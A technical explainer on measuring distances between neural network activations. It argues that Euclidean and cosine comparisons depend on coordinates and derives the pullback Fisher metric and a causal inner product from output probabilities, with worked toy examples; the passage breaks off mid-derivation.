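# Measuring distance between neural network activations by their effect on outputs

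## Why a network does not fix the distances between its activations

A neural network computes its output in stages, and the vectors it produces along the way are its activations. Much research into how networks work consists of comparing these vectors, for example to find which ones lie close together or how far an intervention has moved one. These comparisons need a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Most researchers use the Euclidean rule, which gives the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. An output-based metric instead counts two activations as close if the network goes on to produce nearly the same output from both.

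The case against simply using Euclidean distance starts with the algebraic fact that networks with quite different distances between their activations can compute exactly the same function, and therefore have the same training loss.

### From an activation to a prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. The activation, written h, is the vector at a chosen layer and position, and in current models it has thousands of coordinates. After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, which gives the final representation, λ. The unembedding matrix has one row γ_y for each token y. The dot product of λ with that row is the token's logit,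 a raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(λᵀγ_y) / Σ_z exp(λᵀγ_z)

The usual measure of how far one such distribution, P, is from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero only when P and Q give every token the same probability, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

The layers between an earlier activation h and the output are not linear together, but for small changes they can be summarised by the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of the final representation λ with respect to h. A small change δ in h moves λ by about Jδ.

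A vector space on its own has only addition and scaling. These are enough to tell whether two differences are parallel or one vector is twice another, but not whether two vectors are at right angles, or whether vectors pointing in different directions are equally long. An inner product defines both. Given a symmetric positive definite matrix M, the inner product of u and v is uᵀMv, the length of u is √(uᵀMu), the cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀMv divided by the product of their lengths, and the projection of u onto v is (uᵀMv / vᵀMv)v. Euclidean geometry is the case where M is the identity matrix. In differential geometry, a metric assigns an inner product to every point, and this inner product can vary between points. The pullback Fisher metric, which combines J with the output probabilities, is a metric of this kind.

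### The same predictions at different distances

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, put the difficulty in two lines. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every final representation λ by Aλ, and replace every unembedding row γ by A⁻ᵀγ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose. Then

(Aλ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀγ) = λᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀγ = λᵀγ

and every logit is what it was before. So is every probability, and therefore the training loss, which depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. Lengths and cosines do change, unless A happens to preserve them.

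A toy model with two tokens and a two-dimensional final representation shows how much the distances can change. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) and (0, 3), and let three inputs produce the final representations a = (2, 1), b = (2, −1) and c = (5, 1). Let A triple the second coordinate of each representation. Its inverse transpose then divides the second coordinate of each unembedding row by three.

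| | Original coordinates | After A |
|---|---|---|
| Final representations a, b, c | (2, 1), (2, −1), (5, 1) | (2, 3), (2, −3), (5, 3) |
| Unembedding rows | (1, 0), (0, 3) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Cosine of a and b | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| Distance from a to b | 2 | 6 |
| Distance from a to c | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of the first token from a, b, c | 0.27, 0.99, 0.88 | 0.27, 0.99, 0.88 |
| KL divergence from a to b, in nats | 3.08 | 3.08 |
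| KL divergence from a to c, in nats | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The nearest neighbour of a is b in one set of coordinates and c in the other, and a cosine that was positive has become negative. Euclidean distance in the new coordinates equals the distance defined by the matrix AᵀA in the old ones. Euclidean distance therefore uses one of many possible inner products, and which one depends on the coordinates in which the network's weights are written.

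Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied this operation to small trained image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix at a hidden layer and its inverse in the next layer. Predictions stayed the same on every test image. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72. Cain reads this as 28 percent of neighbours changing, but for two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.72 means that one or two neighbours differ. A more distorting matrix, which stretched some directions twenty times as much as others, changed the nearest neighbour of 37 percent of the images in a second dataset. Because Cain chose these matrices, the figures show what changes are possible, not what separate training runs would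 produce.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews the converse theorem, which limits this freedom. If two softmax models assign the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible matrix connects their final representations. But the theorem needs exact equality. The same paper proves that the average KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map takes the representations of one to those of the other.

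### Displacements and probes

Researchers mainly extract two things from activations, each a list of numbers as long as h. The first is a steering displacement, a vector v added to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the mean activation on one class of texts from the mean on another. The second is a linear probe, a list of weights w whose dot product wᵀh estimates whether some property is present.

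They behave differently when the coordinates change. If h becomes Ah, a difference between two activations becomes Av. The probe has to become A⁻ᵀw, since only then does it give the same score as before. Mathematicians call v a vector and w a covector, a linear function that takes in vectors and returns numbers. (The unembedding rows are covectors too, which is why they needed the inverse transpose above.)

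Suppose that someone ignores this and steers by adding the probe's weights to the activation. In the toy model, take the probe w = (1, 1), whose score for a is 3. In the new coordinates the same probe is (1, ⅓), and the score is still 3. Adding w to a in the original coordinates raises the two logits by 1 and 3, and the probability of the first token falls from 0.27 to 0.05. Adding the probe's weights in the new coordinates raises the logits by 1 and ⅓, and the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.42. The two models make identical predictions and have the same probe, but steering with it changes the probability in opposite directions. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe's weights to an activation a "basic type mismatch".

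An inner product, given by a matrix M, provides a consistent way to convert between probes and displacements. The displacement that corresponds to a probe w is M⁻¹w, and the probe that corresponds to a displacement v is Mv. When the coordinates change from x to Ax, M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, which preserves the correspondence exactly. If M is the identity, the conversion doesn't change the numbers, so it is easy to overlook.

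Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning a probe into a nonzero displacement can do without M. A rule that worked in all coordinates without M would have to give a displacement that is unchanged by every change of coordinates that leaves the probe unchanged. Those changes include every invertible linear map on the directions that the probe ignores, and every shear that adds some of those directions to the remaining one. The zero vector is the only displacement that all of them leave unchanged.

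The distinction shows up in measurements. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions in three language models, ranging from the plain difference of class means to a discriminant. The discriminant multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance within each class, which in effect turns a displacement into a probe, with the inverse covariance as M. They compared how strongly the directions steered at a fixed KL divergence on unrelated text, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They also needed different rules to carry directions from one model to another, a linear map for displacements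 and the transpose of the reverse map for probes.

### Which claims survive

Some statements about activations remain true when the coordinates change. Yao and colleagues sort common statements by the largest set of coordinate changes that leaves them true.

| Allowed change of coordinates | Claims that survive it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Rank and span of centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; canonical correlation between two sets of activations |
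| Rotation or reflection, one overall scale, plus a shift | Also angles between directions, rankings of nearest neighbours, leading principal components |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Also norms, distances, the size of a steering intervention, the reconstruction error of a learned dictionary of features |

Parallelism belongs in the top row because any A preserves it. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", the two stay parallel under A. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove that, under suitable conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that share an output distribution or in none of them. The idea that concepts are directions does not depend on an inner product, although the cosines that researchers offer as evidence for it do.

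How much this matters in practice depends on which matrices A a real architecture can absorb into its weights. Yao and colleagues treat invariance to these matrices as a minimum requirement, because a quantity that changes under them cannot be a property of the function that the network computes. The allowed matrices differ between parts of the network. Inside an attention head, where the model compares query and key vectors by dot product, any invertible matrix can transform the queries if its inverse transpose transforms the keys. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token order, restricts this to a separate rotation and scaling of each pair of coordinates, which still changes cosines. The residual stream allows much less freedom. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, uses the fact that the common normalisation step RMSNorm commutes with rotations, so a single rotation shared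 by all layers leaves the model's function exactly the same and preserves every angle. The final representation allows an intermediate amount of freedom. RMSNorm usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that the next linear layer can absorb this gain exactly. Where the unembedding matrix has its own weights, this permits the same kind of stretch as in the toy model, though a standard transformer cannot absorb an arbitrary A.

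Yao and colleagues give a practical example, KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on the cosine similarity between them. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function can therefore make it discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose replacing cosine similarity with the squared distance (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that the model produces. This distance is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, so the change of coordinates cancels out.

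### The case for Euclidean distance

An obvious objection is that researchers study one trained network, not an abstract class of equivalent networks. Training depends on the choice of coordinates, even if the loss does not.

Some training methods constrain the coordinates by design. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed for simple linear models that cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary or an artefact of the regularisation. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, answers that the problem disappears if the vectors are held to unit length throughout training, as in contrastive image–text models, but not if they are normalised only afterwards. The ordinary softmax model described above does not constrain its unembedding rows in this way.

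A penalty on the sum of squared weights also breaks the symmetry, because rotations preserve that sum but few other transformations do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe how, as such a penalty shrinks to zero, the directions of word and context vectors come to depend, up to a rotation, only on which words follow which contexts in the data. Cosines between these vectors would then be meaningful facts about language. However, the result treats context vectors as free parameters and assumes at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, while real models have far fewer.

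The best-known version of the defence relies on gradient descent. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts. To drive the probability of an impossible token towards zero, the language model needs a very large dot product between the change in λ when the context switches a concept on and the change in γ when the token does. Long vectors or well-aligned ones would work equally well, but gradient descent increases a dot product by adding to each vector a multiple of the other, which pulls the two into line. For two unrelated concepts, the probabilities alone force the token change of one to have zero dot product with the context change of the other. So once each concept's token change and context change point the same way, the token changes of unrelated concepts are at right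 angles in the ordinary Euclidean sense.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between the token and context directions of the same concept. In the language model LLaMA-2, the alignment was much weaker, but token directions for different concepts were still nearly orthogonal. The alignment theorem covers a simplified part of the training problem, and Jiang and colleagues say that their conditions for orthogonality can fail in practice. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that the theory applies only to the last layer and report the objection that near-orthogonality is to be expected in high dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

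The choice of optimiser may also affect the geometry of activations. A gradient is a covector, but gradient descent subtracts it from the weights as if it were a displacement, so every step uses Euclidean geometry. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each coordinate separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained transformers that started out computing the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. They stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam the products of their query and key matrices ended up 56 percent apart. Jiang and colleagues saw similar linear structure when they ran their simulations with Adam, so parallel directions may well be robust to the choice of optimiser, but exact angles seem less so.

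I don't think the defence fails, and neither do Yao and colleagues, who accept that the geometry of a trained network is a fact about that network. But they ask anyone who claims more to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which few studies do. The defence gives reason to expect Euclidean angles between concepts to carry some meaning at the last layer. It offers little evidence about earlier layers, and none about whether Euclidean length tracks the effect on the output. In the original coordinates of the toy model, b is closer to a than c is, yet going from a to b changes the prediction three times as much as going from a to c.

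## Deriving a distance from the output probabilities

The KL divergence between two predictions gives a number for any pair of activations, but it does not define angles or a way to project one direction onto another. For small changes in activation, however, it is close to a quadratic function of the change, and the matrix of that function, the pullback Fisher metric G, defines an inner product. G is called a "pullback" because it is built by choosing a measure of change for the network's output and carrying it back through the layers to the activation.

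### A model with three tokens

A very small model supplies the numbers for this derivation and for later examples. It has three tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its activation has three coordinates. The later layers compute λ₁ = h₁ and λ₂ = 2h₂, and h₃ has no effect. The Jacobian is therefore the same at every activation:

J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0]]

At the starting activation, h₁ = ln 2 and h₂ = 0. This gives λ = (ln 2, 0) and logits of ln 2, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities p = (½, ¼, ¼).

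### From KL divergence to a matrix

Let ψ(λ) = log Σ_z exp(λᵀγ_z) be the log-normaliser, the amount that the softmax subtracts from every logit so that the probabilities sum to one. Then log P(y) = λᵀγ_y − ψ(λ).

Now let the final representation move from λ to λ + Δ, and the prediction from P to Q. The log-ratio of the two probabilities of token y is ψ(λ + Δ) − ψ(λ) − Δᵀγ_y. Averaging it over P gives

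KL(P‖Q) = ψ(λ + Δ) − ψ(λ) − Δᵀγ̄

where γ̄ = Σ_y P(y)γ_y is the mean unembedding row under the current prediction. This holds exactly, for a Δ of any size.

The next step is to differentiate ψ. Its gradient is γ̄, so the formula above is the height of ψ above its own tangent plane at λ. The first-order terms cancel, and for small Δ the curvature of ψ determines what remains. The gradient of P(y) is P(y)(γ_y − γ̄), so differentiating γ̄ gives

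∇²ψ = Σ_y P(y)(γ_y − γ̄)(γ_y − γ̄)ᵀ = H

The Hessian of the log-normaliser, its matrix of second derivatives H, is therefore the covariance of the unembedding rows, with each token weighted by its current probability. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes the same matrix as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of token probabilities. To second order, KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.

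What remains is to replace Δ by the change in the activation. A small change δ moves λ by Jδ, plus an error of order δ² because the layers are curved. That error affects the KL divergence only at third order, since the divergence has no first-order term for it to enter. Hence

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, a paper on steering, prove this with a remainder of order δ³.

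The step δ changes the logit of token y by (Jδ)ᵀγ_y, and the quadratic form δᵀGδ is the variance of these changes across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A step that raises every logit by the same amount has zero length, as it should, because the softmax cancels it. A step that changes only the logit of a very improbable token is very short.

In the three-token model, γ̄ = (½, ¼), and

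H = [[0.25, −0.125], [−0.125, 0.1875]]

Multiplying by J on both sides gives G. Its row and column for h₃ are zero, and the block for h₁ and h₂ is

[[0.25, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]]

| Step of 0.1 | Predicted, ½δᵀGδ | Exact KL(P‖Q) | Exact KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along h₁ | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Along h₂ | 0.00375 | 0.00387 | 0.00399 |
| Along h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction along h₂ is about 3 percent too low. The leading error is one sixth of the third central moment of the logit changes, which measures how lopsided they are. This error is zero along h₁ because the only token whose logit changes has probability ½. The last column shows that the two directions of the KL divergence nearly agree. Grosse (2013) explains in *Fisher information* that they have the same second derivative where the distributions coincide, so the asymmetry appears only at third order. The choice of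 KL divergence also matters little here because, as Zhang (2025) notes in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, every sufficiently smooth member of a broad family, the f-divergences, leads to the same matrix apart from a constant factor.

G also changes angles. The axes h₁ and h₂ are perpendicular in Euclidean space, but under G the cosine of the angle between them is −0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.75) = −0.58. Raising h₁ takes probability away from the second token and raising h₂ takes it away from the first, so the two steps partly cancel. A step of 0.1 along both axes at once gives a KL divergence of 0.0025, less than the step along h₂ alone.

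The approximation also holds in trained networks. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to activations in 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The approximation can be less accurate for larger steps, because both J and H can change along the way.

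G is also far from Euclidean in practice. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, and approximated it by the closest multiple of the identity matrix. The median relative error was at least 0.978 at every layer, where zero would mean that G was Euclidean up to scale. This error mostly reflects how few directions have much weight. A metric that gave equal weight to 30 of the 768 directions and none to the rest would have an error of 0.98. The effective rank, which counts those directions more directly, had a median of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11.

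### The same matrix in optimisation

G was already familiar to researchers who train networks, as the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. The training loss when the correct token is y is −log P(y) = ψ(λ) − λᵀγ_y. Its second derivative with respect to the activation has two parts:

JᵀHJ + Σ_k (γ̄ − γ_y)_k ∇²λ_k

The first part comes from the curvature of the softmax, and the second from the curvature of the layers that compute λ. The index k runs over the coordinates of λ. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part, which is G. G does not depend on the correct token, because γ_y enters the loss only through a term linear in λ.

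Dropping the second part is justified because it averages to zero when y is a random token drawn from the model's own prediction, since the average of γ_y is then γ̄. G is therefore the expected curvature of the loss when the model's probabilities are correct. Under G, unlike under the full Hessian, a step's squared length is never negative.

Because of this equivalence, methods for multiplying a vector by a Gauss–Newton matrix without storing the matrix also work for activations. Training usually involves derivatives with respect to the weights, as in natural gradient descent, which uses Fisher information to choose a weight update. Here the weights stay fixed and only the activation varies.

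### Why Fisher information

One could measure a change in the output differently, for instance by summing the squared changes in the probabilities. Written in terms of small changes dp in the probabilities, the squared length under G is

δᵀGδ = Σ_y dp(y)² / p(y)

This is the Fisher–Rao metric on probability distributions. It divides each squared change by p(y), unlike a plain sum of squares, so a given absolute change counts for more when the token is improbable.

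The argument for this division is that it keeps the sum the same when an outcome is split in two at random. Suppose that the first token, with probability ½, is replaced by two spellings of the same word, and a fair coin chooses between them. The choice of spelling adds no information about the text. If the word's probability changes by 0.02, then before the split it contributes 0.0004 to the plain sum of squares and 0.0008 to the Fisher–Rao sum. After the split, each spelling has probability ¼ and changes by 0.01. Together they contribute only 0.0002 to the plain sum, but still 0.0008 to the Fisher–Rao sum.

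By Chentsov's original theorem, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only metric, up to an overall scale, that has this invariance on all models with finitely many outcomes, which include distributions over a vocabulary. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, states the theorem in terms of sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose nothing relevant to telling a model's distributions apart, such as the word without its spelling. The metric must preserve lengths under every sufficient statistic. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) and *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) reach the same conclusion from a requirement that looks weaker, that processing the outcomes should never make two distributions easier to tell apart.

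A theorem about all models at once could still allow another natural metric on one particular family of distributions. Dowty addresses this for exponential families. The softmax with a fixed unembedding matrix is such a family, with λ as its parameter and γ_y as its sufficient statistic. Dowty's theorem requires invariance only under that statistic. It also requires that n independent draws multiply every squared length by n, and that the metric satisfy a mild continuity condition. Again, only multiples of the Fisher–Rao metric meet these requirements.

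The theorem depends on treating tokens as labels without meaning. Shuffling the vocabulary leaves every Fisher–Rao length unchanged, so moving probability from "large" to "big" counts the same as moving it from "large" to "green", if the probabilities involved are equal. Someone who wants the distance to reflect meaning may reasonably reject this. A Wasserstein distance would treat the two cases differently because it weights each movement of probability by how different the tokens are, but it requires specifying that difference for every pair of tokens. The theorem also doesn't determine which output to measure. G as defined here covers the next-token prediction at one position, although an activation in a transformer can also influence predictions at later positions.

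### Pullback metrics in generative models

Researchers working on generative models pulled metrics back through neural networks before anyone applied the idea to steering language models. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, studied variational autoencoders. In these models an encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector z, and a decoder turns z into a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. Distances between latent vectors have no natural units, so they measured distances between the decoded images. If J is the Jacobian of a decoder without noise, a small step δ in z has squared length δᵀJᵀJδ. With noise, the expected metric becomes

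J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation.

To test the new distance, they clustered latent vectors of handwritten digits with k-means, once using Euclidean distance and once using the new one. The F-measure, which scores how well the clusters match the true digits, rose from 78 to 94 percent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65 to 81 percent for 5, 6 and 9. They also had to redesign the decoder's variance network so that its uncertainty grew away from the training data, where ordinary networks gave arbitrary values. The gain therefore comes from the new distance and the redesigned network together.

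This construction needs a sensible distance between observations, such as pixel differences, which categorical data lack. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by treating the decoder's output as a probability distribution and pulling back the Fisher–Rao metric. This method works for any decoder with a differentiable KL divergence. On images of the digit 1, the new metric did about as well as the older one, and regularising the decoder's uncertainty mattered more than the choice of metric. The experiment therefore supports using the Fisher–Rao metric more for its generality than for any gain in accuracy on images.

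For a transformer, the activation h replaces z, and the remaining layers with the softmax replace the decoder. The work on autoencoders assumes that the decoder is an immersion, so every small latent step changes the output to first order. Transformers may not satisfy this assumption, and the three-token model does not, because h₃ is a null direction. Zhang therefore describes the pulled-back matrix as a genuine metric only on the directions that affect the output.

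### Replacing H by the identity

*Latent Space Oddity* used JᵀJ, without H. The same matrix can be used in a language model, where it measures the Euclidean distance the final representation moves. It ranks the directions of activation space by the Jacobian's singular values, the factors by which J stretches them. In the three-token model these are 2 for h₂, 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₃.

The table compares the two choices for three directions of Euclidean length one. The last column uses a second input with h₂ ≈ −1.75, where λ = (ln 2, −ln 33) and the probabilities are 0.66, 0.01 and 0.33.

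| Direction | Squared length under JᵀJ | Under G, p = (½, ¼, ¼) | Under G, p = (0.66, 0.01, 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| h₂ | 4 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| (0.92, 0.38, 0) | 1.44 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

At the first input, JᵀJ and G both rank h₂ first, but they order the other two directions differently. The mixed direction moves λ further than h₁, but it raises the logits of the first two tokens by similar amounts, so it changes their relative probability very little. At the second input, the order under G is the reverse of the order under JᵀJ. The Jacobian has not changed, and h₂ still moves λ twice as far as h₁, but h₂ now acts on a token with a probability of 1 percent, so it has little effect on the prediction.

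JᵀJ also has the coordinate problem of Euclidean distance. Replacing λ with Aλ and adjusting the unembedding rows to match changes J to AJ and H to A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹. The two changes cancel in G, but JᵀJ becomes JᵀAᵀAJ. For example, if A halves the second coordinate of λ in the three-token model, h₁ and h₂ both have length one under the new JᵀJ.

Ranking directions by their length under G still depends on the coordinates chosen for h. G gives a displacement the same length in any coordinates, but the ranking compares steps of equal Euclidean size, and changing the coordinates changes which steps are equal. For example, if we replace h₂ with 2h₂, the squared length of a unit step along that coordinate at the first input falls from 0.75 to 0.19, and h₁ ranks above it. Zhang makes the same point about eigenvalues and suggests computing them in standardised coordinates before comparing layers or checkpoints.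 A claim about the "most influential direction" must therefore also specify which steps count as equal.

There are cases where the identity is the right choice. *Pulling back information geometry* estimated its metric from KL divergences, and *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) gives a closed form for decoders with independent Gaussian outputs:

J_μᵀ diag(1/σ²) J_μ + J_σᵀ diag(2/σ²) J_σ

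If a network predicts real numbers with noise whose standard deviation σ is constant and equal for all outputs, the second term vanishes and the first is JᵀJ/σ². The Fisher metric is then JᵀJ, up to scale. The covariance of a softmax changes with the prediction, so its noise is not constant.

JᵀJ can also suit questions that are not about the next token. When a model is nearly certain of its prediction, H is close to zero, so every direction has a length near zero under G. At λ = (10, 0) in the three-token model, the squared length of h₁ is 0.00009 under G but still 1 under JᵀJ. An activation at such a point may hold information that matters elsewhere in the computation, and one can then take the Jacobian of a different target. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) discusses metrics that measure change at an intermediate layer of a generator, since pixel differences often measure poorly how images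 differ. The target layer then needs its own metric, and using the identity there again depends on the layer's coordinates. For the effect on the next-token prediction, G is the better choice because it predicts a quantity that one can measure directly.

### Three kinds of distance

People use "Fisher distance" for three different quantities, which agree only when the change in activation, δ, is small. The first is the local length √(δᵀGδ), where G is the metric at one activation. It requires evaluating G only once, and the same matrix also gives angles and projections, but it ignores any change in the metric along δ.

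The length of a path adds up the local lengths of many small steps, with G evaluated afresh at each one:

L = ∫ √(ḣ(t)ᵀ G(h(t)) ḣ(t)) dt

where ḣ is the rate of change of h along the path. Two paths between the same activations can have different lengths, and the shortest is not usually the straight line. In *Pulling back information geometry*, a model of human movement decoded the straight line between two latent vectors into implausible motion, while the shortest path produced reasonable poses throughout.

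The Fisher–Rao distance between two outputs p and q needs neither a path nor a Jacobian:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

Substituting x_i = 2√p_i gives dx_i² = dp_i²/p_i, so the Fisher–Rao metric becomes ordinary Euclidean length. Because the probabilities sum to one, x lies on a sphere of radius 2, where the shortest path between two points is an arc of a great circle. The distance is the radius times the angle between the points, and it cannot exceed π. *Pulling back information geometry* omits the factor of 2, which halves every distance. With the factor, the KL divergence is approximately ½d² for nearby distributions, which matches the formula for G.

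In the three-token model, moving from (h₁, h₂) = (ln 2, 0) to (0, ½ ln 2) changes the probabilities from (½, ¼, ¼) to (¼, ½, ¼).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Local length, with G at the starting activation | 0.575 |
| Length of the straight path | 0.589 |
| Length of the path along h₁ first, then h₂ | 0.680 |
| Fisher–Rao distance between the two outputs | 0.588 |

The exact KL divergence is 0.1733, and half the squared Fisher–Rao distance is 0.1728. The local length gives 0.165, about 5 percent too low.

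No path can be shorter than the Fisher–Rao distance between its endpoints, because every path of activations produces a path of distributions. In this model the shortest path is exactly that long, because h₁ and h₂ can be chosen to produce any distribution that gives all three tokens positive probability. Real language models can't produce every such distribution over their vocabularies. Llama-3-8B has a final representation with 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so the distributions it can produce form a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions in a much higher-dimensional space. The great-circle arc between two of these distributions generally leaves the surface, and the shortest path the model can follow is then longer than the Fisher–Rao distance. A path that starts and ends at the same prediction but passes through different ones has positive length, even though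 the Fisher–Rao distance between its endpoints is zero.

Steering and comparing directions require the local metric, and interpolation requires a path, but comparing two outputs requires only their probabilities. Picozzi compared ten language models with different architectures and tokenisers by measuring the Fisher–Rao distances between each model's predictions for the same set of texts, then checking whether the models ranked the pairs of texts similarly. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, against 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. Some of that agreement is expected because all the models learned to predict text.

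A small enough Euclidean distance between two final representations still guarantees similar predictions, but distant representations can also have similar predictions. Zhang proves that the Fisher–Rao distance between two predictions is at most ‖W‖/√2 times the Euclidean distance between the final representations, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix. In the example above, the bound is 0.693 and the true distance is 0.588.

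## A single fixed metric from the unembedding matrix

The pullback Fisher metric differs from one activation to the next, so the angle between two directions depends on the input. A researcher who asks whether a model represents two concepts independently would often prefer a single answer. Park and colleagues proposed a fixed inner product for this purpose in the 2023 paper that also described the coordinate freedom of the final layer. Computing it requires only the unembedding matrix, without inputs or derivatives. They derived it from relations between words, without using KL divergence, but its matrix is a special case of the softmax Fisher matrix H.

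### Concepts as pairs of words

In this framework, a concept is a binary factor that depends on the context and influences the next word, such as whether the word is masculine or feminine. Counterfactual pairs, or pairs of words that differ only in that factor, define the concept. For male⇒female, these include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if a word exists for every combination of their values. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male⇒female and English⇒French. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable because they cannot vary independently.

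A concept W has a direction u_W among the unembedding rows if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two rows is a positive multiple of u_W. This direction is a linear probe for W. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λᵀ(γ_queen − γ_king), which is a positive multiple of λᵀu_W. A probe trained on text can also pick up correlated concepts, for instance if most of the French text in its training data is about men. The direction u_W avoids this because it comes from word pairs that differ only in W.

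Contexts have a direction too. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" lead to different probabilities for masculine and feminine words, but should not differ in their effect on separable concepts such as language. If the final representations of all such pairs of contexts differ by a positive multiple of one vector v_W, then v_W is the displacement that steers the concept. Adding c·v_W to λ changes the log-odds between two words that differ only in a separable concept Z by a multiple of c·v_Wᵀu_Z. Steering W should leave these log-odds alone, so

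v_Wᵀu_W > 0 and v_Wᵀu_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W.

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one whose matrix M satisfies u_WᵀMu_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. They then prove that M maps the probe for a concept, u_W, to its steering direction, v_W, up to a positive factor. Like v_W, the vector Mu_W has a positive dot product with u_W and a zero dot product with u_Z for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. If u_W and these u_Z together span the space, only one direction meets these conditions.

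Two separable concepts need four words, one more than the three-token model has. Suppose that "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen" have the unembedding rows (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The male⇒female direction is then (1, 0), and the lower⇒upper (capitalisation) direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the four logits by 0, 1, 1 and 2, which makes both feminine and capitalised words more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises them by 0, 1, 0 and 1, which changes only the gender. A causal inner product has to map (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, −1).

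### Estimating the inner product

Park and colleagues find M by making an assumption about the vocabulary, because solving directly for a matrix that makes separable concepts orthogonal would require the directions of too many concepts. They assume that if γ is the row of a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its scores v_Wᵀγ and v_Zᵀγ on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the list of words, and the two scores could well be correlated in running text.

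Take as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, d. Scale their directions to length one under M and make them the columns of a matrix B. Orthogonality then means BᵀMB = I, so M⁻¹ = BBᵀ. The columns of MB are the steering directions, and because their scores are uncorrelated,

BᵀM Cov(γ) MB = D⁻¹

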